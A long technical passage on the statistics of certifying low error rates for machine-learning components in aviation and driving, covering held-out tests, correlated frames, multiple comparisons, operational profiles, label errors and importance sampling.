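The thousands of labelled images that developers already have from training are unsuitable for estimating the error rate, because training selects the network's internal settings to produce few errors on those images. A large network can even memorize individual examples, and its error rate on them is then weak evidence of its error rate on new ones.

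A bound based on training errors has to hold for every network the training could have produced, not only the one it did. Delseny and colleagues describe a classic version in which the gap between the training error and the true error is roughly the square root of V/N, where N is the number of training examples and V is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the model is. If V is 100,000, a gap of 1 in 100,000 requires about 10^15 examples, and even Pai's tolerance of 0.012 requires about 700 million. Delseny and colleagues note that most of the older bounds are too loose at realistic sample sizes to explain why deep networks work as well as they do. Researchers have proved tighter bounds for some cases and are looking for more.

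A held-out test avoids the problem because the network is fixed before it is run on the test images. The testers therefore need a bound for only one network, however many internal settings it has. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, argued that researchers should change how they usually report results and use this kind of bound.

Pai suggests that his formula could also determine the size of the training set, but it has no term for the number of networks that training could select from. The formula is therefore valid for held-out test images but not for the images used in training.

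### Frames that are not independent

A camera that takes ten images per second can produce 26,393 images in about 44 minutes. Most of them would be near-duplicates with related errors, so the binomial formula would give a bound that is much too low.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If the images come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between errors in the same group, then

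design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

effective number of cases = number of images / design effect

With r = 0, the errors are unrelated and every image counts as one case. With r = 1, the network gets all the images in a group right or all of them wrong, so each group counts as one case.

Suppose each approach to a sign contributes 12 images, and r is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.5 = 6.5. To match 6,500 independent images, the testers need about 42,000 images from about 3,500 approaches. With only one image from each approach, they would need 6,500 approaches, so taking 12 times as many images per approach reduces the number of approaches by slightly less than half.

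Testers can estimate r from the pattern of errors in a trial run. If the network makes no errors, they can't estimate r this way, and the cautious choice is to count each approach as a single case. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* allows for this by counting "units", which can be single frames or whole recorded sequences. Even whole approaches may not be independent. A hundred approaches to the same sign on one afternoon share the same paint, background and weather, so the testers may have to treat them as one group.

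### Stopping when the result looks good

The table of permitted errors is valid only if the testers choose a row before they start. Suppose they instead plan to stop after 3,000 cases if there are no errors, continue to 4,740 if there are some, and continue to 6,300 if there are still too many, applying the table's limit at each stage. A component whose error rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 then has three chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 9.4%. If the testers kept adding stages indefinitely, it would eventually pass.

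The simplest remedy is to fix the number of cases in advance. Testers who want to check the results during testing can divide the 5% between the planned checks. With three checks at 1.67% each, stopping at the first check would take about 4,100 error-free cases instead of 3,000.

If the developers retrain the network during a test, they have to restart the count from zero, because the earlier successes came from a different network.

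### Choosing among many models

Developers often train several networks, run them all on the same test set and keep the best one. That network may have scored best only by chance on these particular images. If 20 networks all have true error rates just over the limit and their results are independent, the probability that at least one passes at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

In practice the networks tend to fail on the same images, so the true figure is probably lower, but it is hard to calculate. The union bound gets around this difficulty. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not they are independent. With K networks, testers can therefore keep the overall risk at 5% by testing each network at a risk of 0.05/K. For an error-free test, this requires

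n ≈ ln(K/0.05) / p

For an error-rate limit of 1 in 1,000, developers need about 6,000 test cases to compare 20 networks and about 9,900 to compare 1,000. The number of cases grows slowly with the number of networks, so comparing many candidates is feasible if developers plan for it.

The correction works only if the developers fix the list of networks before they see any test results. If they look at the errors, design a new network to avoid them and test it on the same images, they have started to train on the test set. Correcting for the number of networks they built is then not enough, because different results would have led them to build different networks. It is safest to choose the network using a separate validation set and to use the test set only once.

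### A runway detector tested in simulation

In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) applied many of these precautions to a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. They worked with Xwing, which was developing an autonomous cargo aircraft. In their safety analysis, they allowed the network a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per approach.

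The held-out test set contained 3,488 real images from nine flights. No landing had images in both the training set and the test set, so near-duplicates couldn't appear in both. Under the proposed procedure, a separate certification team also runs the network on the test images and returns the results to the developers.

Nine flights are too few to verify the target. Each flight contributed an average of about 388 images. Even with a correlation of only 0.1 between errors on the same flight, the design effect would be about 40, making the 3,488 images equivalent to about 88 independent ones. If the testers counted each flight as one case, nine flights without a failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 28%. Directly verifying a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure.

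The team therefore estimated the failure probability in a flight simulator, varying only the angle of descent and the distance to the runway. They used an algorithm from *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023). In each round, the algorithm fits a statistical model that predicts where the detector will fail, then selects three new conditions to simulate: one where the prediction is most uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside a region where failures seem likely.

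After 333 rounds, Moss and colleagues had tested 999 simulated images and found 571 failures. The algorithm searches for failures on purpose, so the 57% of tested images that failed overstates the detector's failure rate. To correct for this, they used the fitted model to predict the outcome for every combination of angle and distance, and weighted each combination by how likely it is on a real approach. This gave an estimate of 5.8 failures in 1,000. If they had chosen 999 images at random from the same operational profile, they would have expected about six failures, for which the exact 95% upper bound is about 12 in 1,000.

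The estimate is 58 times the target, so the detector failed. Durand and colleagues say they stopped the algorithm early to illustrate what a developer can do after a failed test. They report the same figure of 5.8 in 1,000 after only 33 rounds, or 99 images, whereas Moss and colleagues found that the estimate took just over 400 to settle. The two papers also assume different spreads of angles and distances, which makes the identical results hard to explain.

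Even a much better result would not have been enough to accept the detector. The figure is an estimate, not an upper confidence bound, and it depends on the fitted model being right about conditions that nobody simulated. It is also the probability of missing the runway in one image, while the target applies to a whole approach. Moss and colleagues stress that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed operational profile, and suggest checking the simulator against selected real flights.

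Durand and colleagues suggest that either the operator could switch the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where they say it would meet the target, or the developers could improve the network. In the second case, they would let the certification team tell the developers what general kinds of failure it had found, but not give them the images. This reduces the risk that the developers will fit the next network to the test set. Some risk remains because the descriptions come from the test results, so a new network should ideally be tested on new flights.

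## Checking that the test data represent actual use

An upper confidence bound accounts only for chance in the selection of test cases, so it applies only to the population the testers sampled. If they tested only in summer, a million more summer approaches would give a more precise estimate of the summer error rate, but would not extend the claim to snow-covered signs.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes a network that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so photos taken at random there would give 90.7%. Both testers counted correctly, but their results don't describe actual use because their test sets have the wrong proportions of cats and dogs.

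The test data must also keep matching actual use after the system enters service. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, requires both the developers' data and the images that arrive in service to be independent samples from the same distribution. It mentions a system for diagnosing diabetic eye disease, for which Google and its partners noted differences in image conditions among the problems in real clinics. The National Academies warn that traditional learning theory assumes a single unchanging distribution, and that the resulting algorithms break down when the distribution changes.

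### Estimating the operational profile and reweighting

Developers start by defining the conditions in which the component must work, known as its operational design domain. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA requires this definition for a learned component and expects it to guide the selection and collection of data. However, *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) notes that EASA gives no guidance on what format the definition should take or how to write it. For the sign detector, developers might list light, weather, distance to the sign and dirt on the lens. The most useful conditions to list are those that separate easy images from hard ones.

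Developers estimate how often each operating condition occurs, for example from flight schedules, weather records and camera logs. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) states that it is difficult, if not impossible, to know a program's exact usage profile before its release. Estimating the frequency of every combination of conditions is also difficult, because ten conditions with three values each have 59,049 combinations. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* therefore describes a method in which developers specify only the frequency of each value on its own and how the conditions depend on each other. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations.

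Next, the testers sample within each condition. If 1% of images contain fog, a random sample of 10,000 includes only about 100 of them. The testers can collect 2,000 foggy images instead, as long as they give fog its true weight when they calculate the result:

overall error rate = sum over all conditions of (share of use × error rate in that condition)

Suppose the sign detector has an error rate of 0.001 by day and 0.02 at night.

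| Share of use at night | Contribution of day | Contribution of night | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095 | 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00100 | 0.00195 |
| 20% | 0.80 × 0.001 = 0.00080 | 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.00400 | 0.00480 |

An airline that flies mostly at night can put its own share into the formula without repeating the test.

Reweighting can also correct for a badly balanced test, but the result is less precise than a random sample of the same size would give. The tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs could weight the two results by the German proportions and get 90.7%. The 100 dogs would then carry 43% of the weight, and the result would be only about as precise as one from 335 photos chosen at random.

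The shares of use in each condition are estimates too, and their uncertainty can matter more than that of the error rates. Suppose the testers have 10,000 independent images from each condition, with 10 errors by day and 200 at night. If they know that exactly 5% of use is at night, the 95% upper bound on the overall error rate is about 0.0025. If they instead estimate the 5% from a log of 100 flights, five of them at night, the exact 95% upper bound on the night share is about 10%. With that share, the observed error rates give an overall rate of 0.0029, before allowing for sampling error in the image tests.

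Dong and colleagues include both uncertainties in their calculation. They estimate a share and an error rate for each small region of possible inputs, and treat the two estimates as independent. For one region, this gives

variance of (share × rate) = rate² × variance of share + share² × variance of rate + variance of share × variance of rate

In the example, the first term for night is about 1.9 × 10^-7 and the second is about 4.9 × 10^-9, so uncertainty about night's share contributes almost 40 times as much variance as uncertainty about the error rate. Logging more flights would reduce the variance, whereas photographing more signs at night would hardly change it.

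Dong and colleagues estimate the shares from an existing dataset, which they assume represents actual use. They admit that this may be false, because developers usually balance their training data so that the network learns every category well. They also assume that all the estimates are independent, which can't be exactly right because the shares must add up to 1.

If developers cannot determine the shares, they can require the component to pass for every plausible profile. The National Academies propose a similar goal for research on training, which is to keep the risk below the tolerable level over a range of scenario distributions. Suppose the limit for the sign detector is 0.002 and night could make up 5% to 20% of use. To meet the limit at 20%, the network's error rate at night has to fall from 0.02 to 0.006.

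*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) instead proposes monitoring the profile during use and updating the risk estimate when it changes. If use shifts towards conditions with few tests, developers can run more tests there to bring the estimated upper bound on the risk back down. Work on language models, such as *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), also divides inputs into classes and estimates their shares from a log.

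### How closely the test data must match

Reweighting corrects the share of night images, but it assumes that the night images in the test resemble those in use. If the testers took all their night images at one floodlit airport, the error rate of 0.02 may be far too low for a dark airport.

The total variation distance measures the whole mismatch between two distributions. It is half the sum, over all possible inputs, of the difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to each input. Equivalently, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of inputs. The images that the network gets wrong are one such set, so

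|error rate in use − error rate in test| ≤ total variation distance between use and test

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) includes a short proof of the general version, which holds for any average of values between 0 and 1.

The bound is usually pessimistic because it must also hold for a network that is perfect by day and fails on every night image. When the share of night use rises from 5% to 20% and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.15, but the error rate rises by only 0.00285. If the developers know that the error rate is between 0.001 and 0.02 in every situation, they can get a tighter bound by multiplying the distance by the difference between these two rates, 0.019. In this example, the tighter bound equals the actual increase of 0.00285.

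Even a tiny mismatch between the test data and actual use can invalidate a claimed error rate of 1 in 10,000. Suppose the test supports a rate of 0.5 in 10,000. Without further knowledge of the network, the test supports the claim only if the distance between the test and use distributions is at most 0.00005. The claim could be false if, for example, one image in 10,000 in use showed a sign half covered in snow, the test included no such images, and the network always got them wrong.

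Comparing samples of images cannot rule out such a small difference in practice. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026), a paper on detecting tampered language models, uses a general inequality that applies here too. If a check uses N independent samples, its probability of raising an alarm can differ between two distributions by at most N times the distance between them. With a distance of 0.0001 and 1,000 images, the maximum difference is 0.1. A check with a 5% risk of a false alarm would therefore detect the mismatch at most 15% of the time, even if its designers knew both distributions exactly.

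Testers don't know the probability of each input in the test data or in actual use, so they have to compare frequencies in samples. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) sorts inputs into a fixed number of cells and estimates the distance between the two distributions from the share of each sample in each cell. Suppose testers sort images into 100 equally common cells. Two samples of 10,000 images from the same population would appear to be about 0.056 apart by chance. This apparent distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 0.0001 would take about 3 billion images in each sample. Even then, the comparison would miss a difference in the proportion of snow-covered signs if they fell into the same cell as clean ones.

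Finer comparisons quickly become unmanageable. Cima and colleagues point out that a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 dimensions, and that many statistical methods work poorly with so many. They suggest comparing a few measurable properties, such as altitude, object size, brightness and contrast. Such a comparison can show that the two sets of images come from different populations, but not that they come from the same one, because they may differ in something that nobody measured. Adjusting every image to the same brightness can leave such differences in place, since a brightened dark image may still contain less information than one taken in good light.

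For very low error rates, developers need to rely on how they collected the images. If they draw test images at random from recordings of actual service, the distributions of test and service images match by design until the service changes. Showing that the network works reasonably well in unusual situations also helps, because it limits how much a mismatch can change the overall error rate. If the distance between the distributions is 0.01 and the error rates in any two situations differ by at most 0.01, the overall rate can shift by at most 0.0001.

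### CUBICS and separate estimates for each situation

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose dividing the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night with little wind, and estimating the component's failure rate separately for each. They assume that the rate is roughly constant within a situation, and they update each estimate with data from the field. These data can come from running the component in "shadow mode", where it processes real inputs but its outputs control nothing.

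For each situation, CUBICS counts the correct results r and the failures s. It also uses a prior guess a at the success rate, normally 0.5, which counts as much as two observations:

expected success rate = (r + 2a) / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no data, the uncertainty is 1 and the expected rate is the prior guess. The method weights each situation's estimate by how often that situation seems to occur, which gives an overall success rate with its own uncertainty. When the situation is uncertain, the method splits the evidence among the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, a failure that happened with 80% probability in dry weather and 20% in rain adds 0.8 failures to the dry-weather count and 0.2 to the rain count.

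Herd and colleagues ran a simulation with eight situations, 5,000 operating cycles and failure rates that they had set. The estimates approached these true rates but remained less certain for rare situations. The researchers then trained YOLOv12-Large, an object detector, on BDD100K, a public collection of driving images, and evaluated it on the collection's 10,000 validation images. The results for detecting people included the following:

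| Situation | Detected | Missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |

The pooled detection rate of 0.653 hides the poor result in fog. When CUBICS combined the results from the different situations, it produced the same overall rate, but with 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled estimate. The higher uncertainty reflects both the lack of data in rare situations and the uncertainty about how often they occur.

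Herd and colleagues treat fog at dawn or dusk mainly as a situation that needs more data, but the existing data are already worrying. If the 22 cases are independent, an exact 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 8% to 45%, well below the 65% in clear daylight. Several of those people may have appeared in the same image, which would widen the interval. The experiment also compares conditions within one collection, so it doesn't measure how much performance drops between testing and deployment.

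Estimates for rare situations also depend heavily on the prior guess. The validation images contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS gives an expected detection rate of 0.33, which comes entirely from the guess. For people in fog at dawn or dusk, changing the guess from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the estimate from 0.217 to 0.283, but the same change makes almost no difference in clear daylight.

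Wrong weather labels are a bigger danger. Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-daylight evidence into other situations and concluded that this mainly makes the situations look alike, without creating false confidence. But their formulas imply that it can create false confidence in rare situations. If 5% of the clear-daylight cases were labeled as fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate for that situation would rise from 0.25 to about 0.61, and its uncertainty would fall to a tenth of what it was. The estimate would look fairly certain, although it would be based almost entirely on clear-weather data.

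CUBICS also calculates how often a combination of conditions occurs by multiplying their shares, as if they were independent. Suppose fog occurs 1% of the time, and dawn and dusk together make up 10%. Multiplication gives 0.1% for fog at dawn or dusk, but if half of all fog occurs at those times, the true share is 0.5%. The method never discounts old observations, so its estimates change slowly if performance changes. Its overall estimate also leaves out any situation the developers did not think of. Each condition they add multiplies the number of situations, leaving many with almost no data.

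CUBICS is therefore most useful for finding where a component is weak or untested. Its uncertainty score depends only on the number of observations and the fixed weight of the guess, so it is not an upper confidence bound. Engineers who need a bound can calculate one from the counts in each situation.

### When the labels are wrong

Testers count an error when the network's answer differs from the label, the answer they have recorded as correct. If some labels are wrong, the count is wrong too.

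Labels can be hard to establish even after the event. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can allow a self-driving car's planned movement or intervene. If it allows the movement, later recordings show whether that was safe. If it intervenes, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to reconstruct it with a model, and the label depends on that model. In an illustrative log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes twice without need and twice fails to intervene when it should. If one label in 10,000 were wrong, the log would contain about five wrong labels, more than the monitor's four errors. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that their calculations do not model uncertainty in the labels.

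The size of the effect depends on two properties of the labelling. Its sensitivity is the probability that comparing the network's answer with the label reveals a real error. Its specificity is the probability that the comparison accepts a correct answer. The recorded error rate is then

recorded rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives the correction:

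true rate = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the network has a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, and one label in 1,000 is wrong, regardless of whether the network is right. For a choice between "sign" and "no sign", sensitivity and specificity are both 0.999. The recorded rate is

0.0001 × 0.999 + 0.9999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0011

Testers would record about 11 errors in 10,000 images, ten of them labelling mistakes. The formula recovers the true rate of 0.0001 only if they know the specificity almost exactly. If they believed that the labels wrongly marked 0.9 in 1,000 correct answers as errors, they would calculate an error rate of 0.0002, double the true value. If they believed 1.1 in 1,000, they would calculate zero.

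To estimate the rate of false flags to within 0.00005 at 95% confidence, someone would have to check about 1.5 million labels of correct answers. The correction is useless in practice once the uncertainty in the false-flag rate is as large as the error rate the testers want to measure. It also fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1, because the labels then give no information about whether the network was right.

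An easier remedy is to re-examine every image where the network and the label disagree. In a test of 100,000 images, there would be only about 110 of these, and careful reviewers could remove nearly all the false flags.

The re-examination can't find errors that the network and the label share. Glare or dirt that hides a sign from the network may also hide it from the person labelling the image. The person then labels the image "no sign", and the test counts the network's miss as a correct answer. If this happened with half of the network's misses, the sensitivity would be 0.5, and the measured miss rate would be half the true one. Shared errors therefore make the network look safer than it is, unlike random labelling mistakes, which mostly make a good network look worse.

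Testers can look for mistakes shared by the network and the labels by checking a random sample of the images where the two agree. Showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of these images contain a shared mistake takes about 30,000 checks that find none. It may be easier to use another source to label the images. An accurate airport map and the aircraft's recorded position show where the signs are, even when they are hard to see in the image.

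### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some systems use out-of-distribution detection, which checks each input for signs that it differs from the training data and rejects it if it seems too unfamiliar. One method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike those the autoencoder learned from. Another method compares several networks, because Cima and colleagues expect them to behave differently from each other on unfamiliar data.

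Such a detector makes two kinds of error, since it can accept an unfamiliar input or reject a familiar one. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the sign-detecting network is wrong on half of those but on only 0.5 in 10,000 of the others. Without a detector, its error rate is about 0.00055. Now add a detector that rejects 90% of unfamiliar images and 1% of familiar ones. The probability that the system accepts an image and gets it wrong is

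0.999 × 0.99 × 0.00005 + 0.001 × 0.10 × 0.5 ≈ 0.00005 + 0.00005 = 0.0001

This result barely supports a claim of 1 in 10,000. If the detector caught only 80% of unfamiliar images, the result would be 0.00015 and the claim would fail. The same would happen if unfamiliar images were twice as common as expected. The claim therefore depends on the detector and on the share of unfamiliar images as much as on the network's tested error rate.

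It is hard to measure how well the detector works because testers can only use unfamiliar images they have thought to collect. The National Academies note that it can be hard to anticipate how novelty will enter a system's environment. A detector that catches 90% of snow-covered signs may catch far fewer signs photographed through a cracked lens.

Rejected images also need a safe response. In the example, the system rejects about 11 images in 1,000, and ten of those are familiar images rejected by mistake. If the software treats a rejected image as having no sign, these mistakes alone raise the miss rate by almost one percentage point. That increase hardly matters for Pai's sign detector, whose limit is 0.124 per image, but it is about 100 times a limit of 1 in 10,000. Rejection is more useful if the system has a fallback, such as telling the pilots that the alert is unavailable.

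Cima and colleagues describe an automated taxiing system that can stop the aircraft when its satellite and inertial navigation show it too far off course, when a conventional vision algorithm's output conflicts with the network's, or when an autoencoder flags the image as unfamiliar. The system's designers did not trust the autoencoder enough to rely on it for safety. Cima and colleagues add that stopping may not be the safest response on a runway, and that recognizing danger may require a monitor as complex as the system it supervises.

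Other monitors check for changes across many inputs. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents one designed to detect when a model's performance has deteriorated, without access to the correct answers. The paper proves that the monitor's false-alarm rate stays close to a level the developers choose, provided there are enough data from the original distribution. A low false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect a real deterioration, and small changes are hard for any monitor to detect. If a change affects one image in 10,000, even an ideal monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate needs at least 8,500 independent images for a 90% chance of detecting it. With two signs per flight and one independent image from each approach, that would take 4,250 flights.

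## Supporting claims about error rates too low to measure directly

An ordinary test can support Pai's budget of 2 missed signs in 10,000 approaches, but the budget is this high only because the pilots remain the main safeguard. If the aircraft taxied without pilots and missing a sign could destroy it, the limit would be about one failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testers would need about 3 billion failure-free hours to support that limit at 95% confidence. With two signs on each four-hour flight, that means 1.5 billion approaches without a miss, even if the learned component were allotted the whole safety target.

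Even a thousand aircraft flying day and night would take 342 years to complete 3 billion hours.

### The infeasibility arguments of 1993

Two papers from 1993 made this case for software in general. Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that classical statistical methods require an impractical amount of testing for life-critical software. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as developers fix faults, also require too much testing. Combining separately written programs does not solve the problem either, because no experiment can show that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

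In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini also considered calculations based on a system's structure and informal arguments from good engineering practice. They accepted that combining different kinds of evidence lets engineers validate higher levels of reliability, but not high enough. They concluded that no solution existed at the time for systems that rely on complex software.

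A short calculation shows how little a record of success supports by itself. Suppose a system has run for t hours without failing, and that all failure rates seemed equally plausible beforehand. Averaging over the rates that remain plausible gives

probability of running another s hours without failure = t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and about a one-in-a-million chance of running a billion.

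These arguments do not rule out testing for less demanding targets. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest", and Pai's budget is also modest. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He expects standards to omit quantification for that reason, so engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

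### How far driverless cars would have to drive

Carmakers face the same problem in miles instead of hours. Salako and Muhammad cite Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) for the argument that road testing alone cannot demonstrate the reliability of driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark was the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

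Measuring the death rate takes much longer than bounding it. To estimate the rate to within 20% at 95% confidence, testers need to observe about (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, which the same hundred cars would need 400 years to complete.

The same arithmetic applies to the mileage an operator publishes. A fleet with 100 million miles and no deaths would have an upper bound of 3 deaths per 100 million miles, almost three times the benchmark. Less severe crashes are more frequent, so a fleet can support claims about them sooner. If human drivers had a certain kind of crash once every 5 million miles, 15 million miles without one would show that the fleet has them no more often.

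Inferring a low death rate from a low rate of minor crashes assumes that the ratio of minor to fatal crashes is the same for driverless cars as for human drivers. The ratio may differ, because a car that never drifts out of its lane could still fail to recognize an overturned lorry. The comparison with human drivers is also unfair if the fleet drives only on slow city streets and the benchmark includes motorways.

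### Searching for failures and weighting them

Random testing is slow because nearly every test case succeeds. Testers can find failures faster if they choose difficult cases on purpose, but the share of failures among those cases is then much higher than in actual use. Importance sampling corrects for this. Write Pr(x) for the probability of input x in the operational profile, q(x) for its probability in the test, and fail(x) for a value that is 1 if the component fails on x and 0 otherwise. Then

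failure rate = sum over all x of Pr(x) × fail(x) = sum over all x of q(x) × [Pr(x) / q(x)] × fail(x)

estimate from n test cases = (1/n) × sum over i from 1 to n of [Pr(x_i) / q(x_i)] × fail(x_i)

Each failure counts in proportion to how much more common its input is in use than in the test.

Suppose fog makes up 1% of the sign detector's images, and the detector fails on one foggy image in 1,000 but never in clear weather. The overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, so testers who sample at random need 10 million images to see about 100 failures. If they make half of the test images foggy, they need only 200,000 images for the same precision. The 100,000 foggy images contain about 100 failures, each weighted by 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 to correct for the extra fog, and the estimate is 100 × 0.02 / 200,000 = 1 in 100,000.

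The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the detector also fails on one clear image in 200,000, perhaps when the sun is low. The true failure rate is then about 1.5 in 100,000. There is a 61% chance that the 100,000 clear images in the test contain no such failure, in which case the testers would not know that their estimate was a third too low. If the images did contain one, its weight would be 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98, and it alone would double the estimate.

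The best test distribution would contain only failures, in proportion to how often each occurs in use. Testers would already need to know the failure rate to construct it, so Moss and colleagues approximate this distribution in their Bayesian safety validation, the method used in the simulated test of the runway detector.

### What the runway estimate takes from its assumptions

The statistical model in their search is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions give similar results. To estimate the failure rate, Moss and colleagues apply it to a grid of 500 by 500 combinations of glide angle and distance to the runway:

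estimated failure rate = sum over grid points of [Pr(x) × predicted fail(x)] / sum over grid points of Pr(x)

where predicted fail(x) is 1 if the model gives at least an even chance of failure. The 999 simulator runs enter the formula only through the fitted model.

Moss and colleagues tested the method on three artificial problems with known answers. After 999 runs, its estimates were within 1% of the true failure probability in all three. When they fitted the same model to conditions chosen without feedback, such as a regular grid or a uniform random sample, the errors were between 17% and 58% in two problems. In the third, the best of these simpler choices came within 0.3%. Ordinary random sampling could not produce an estimate for one problem, even with 252,500 samples.

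In another experiment, Moss and colleagues turned off parts of the search on a problem with two separate failure regions and allowed 90 runs. When the search only refined the boundaries of failures it had already found, the fitted model still classified 96% of the input range correctly, but its estimate of the failure probability was off by 94%. High overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence for a small failure probability, because the few misclassified conditions may include most of the failures.

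The assumed operational profile matters even more when failures are rare. For the runway detector, Moss and colleagues assumed that glide angles follow a bell curve with an average of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose the true standard deviation is 0.55 and a detector fails whenever the angle exceeds some limit.

| Detector fails above | Calculated failure rate (standard deviation 0.5) | True failure rate (standard deviation 0.55) | Ratio |
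|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 degrees | 1.3 in 1,000 | 3.2 in 1,000 | 2.4 |
| 6 degrees | 1 in a billion | 25 in a billion | 25 |

A 10% error in the assumed spread hardly matters for an ordinary target, but it invalidates a claimed error rate of one in a billion. Nobody has enough flight records to check the shape of the curve that far from the average. Some records might also come from unusual approaches, such as those in strong winds, that don't follow the curve at all.

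Another limitation of the simulation is that the search varied only the angle and the distance, so it could not find a failure caused by rain or a worn runway marking. Moss and colleagues say the approach could include roll angle, weather, time of day and different airports. But with six conditions, a grid of the same fineness would have 1.6 × 10^16 points, so they recommend other sampling methods for such cases.

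### Adding up small regions of the input space

Direct testing also needs a correct answer for every test case. Dong and colleagues get more evidence from each labelled example. They divide the input space into very small regions, or cells, and add up the cells' error rates weighted by share of use, as in the calculation for day and night images.

The cells must be so small that all inputs in a cell have the same correct answer. Dong and colleagues rely on the observation that in real image collections, pictures with different correct labels always differ by some minimum amount. The correct label for one image therefore also applies to every slightly altered version of it, and a computer can test the component on thousands of these versions without further labelling.

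Adaptive multilevel splitting, which Dong and colleagues use for images, makes very low local error rates measurable. Simple random sampling would need billions of altered images to find a one-in-a-billion error. Adaptive multilevel splitting first estimates how often an altered image gets part of the way towards causing an error, then how often an image that has got that far gets further. If each step has a probability of 0.1, nine steps multiply to one in a billion. With 1,000 images per step, the method needs only about 9,000 images.

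The weak point is the cells without labelled data. For each of these, Dong and colleagues take the network's majority vote over random inputs from the cell as the correct answer, so a network that is wrong throughout the cell gets a perfect score there. They acknowledge that relying on this vote is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions, and suggest asking people to label more data.

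They tried the method on three sets of artificial data, in which a network classifies points in a square. Two of the sets had 62,500 cells each, and the densest had 250,000.

| Data | Error rate in an ordinary test | Estimate from the cells | Reported 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.0180 | 0.00489 | 0.00490 |
| Sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.00829 | 0.00832 |
| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.00525 | 0.00525 |

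If the test points represent actual use, the ordinary test and the sum over cells measure the same quantity and should roughly agree. But the sum is about a tenth of the test result for the sparse data and two-thirds for the dense data. Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the robustness of these networks, but voting in empty cells would produce this pattern, because sparse data leave more cells empty.

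The upper bounds also look too tight. In the main example, the reported variance is 0.000004, so the standard deviation is 0.002. With that value, Dong and colleagues' formula gives a bound of 0.0088, nearly twice the published figure. The published bounds match the formula only if the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations.

Photographs are much harder to divide into cells. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers, and splitting the range of each number into just five parts would give more than 10^2,000 cells. Dong and colleagues instead use a network to compress each image to 16 numbers, estimate from those numbers how common each image is, and test only a random selection of small regions around existing images. The final estimate is the average of the local error rates, weighted by how common the images are.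 It leaves out inputs far from any existing image, such as snow-covered signs if the collection has none. The calculation also ignores the uncertainty in the weights and the local error rates, assuming that the selection of regions matters more.

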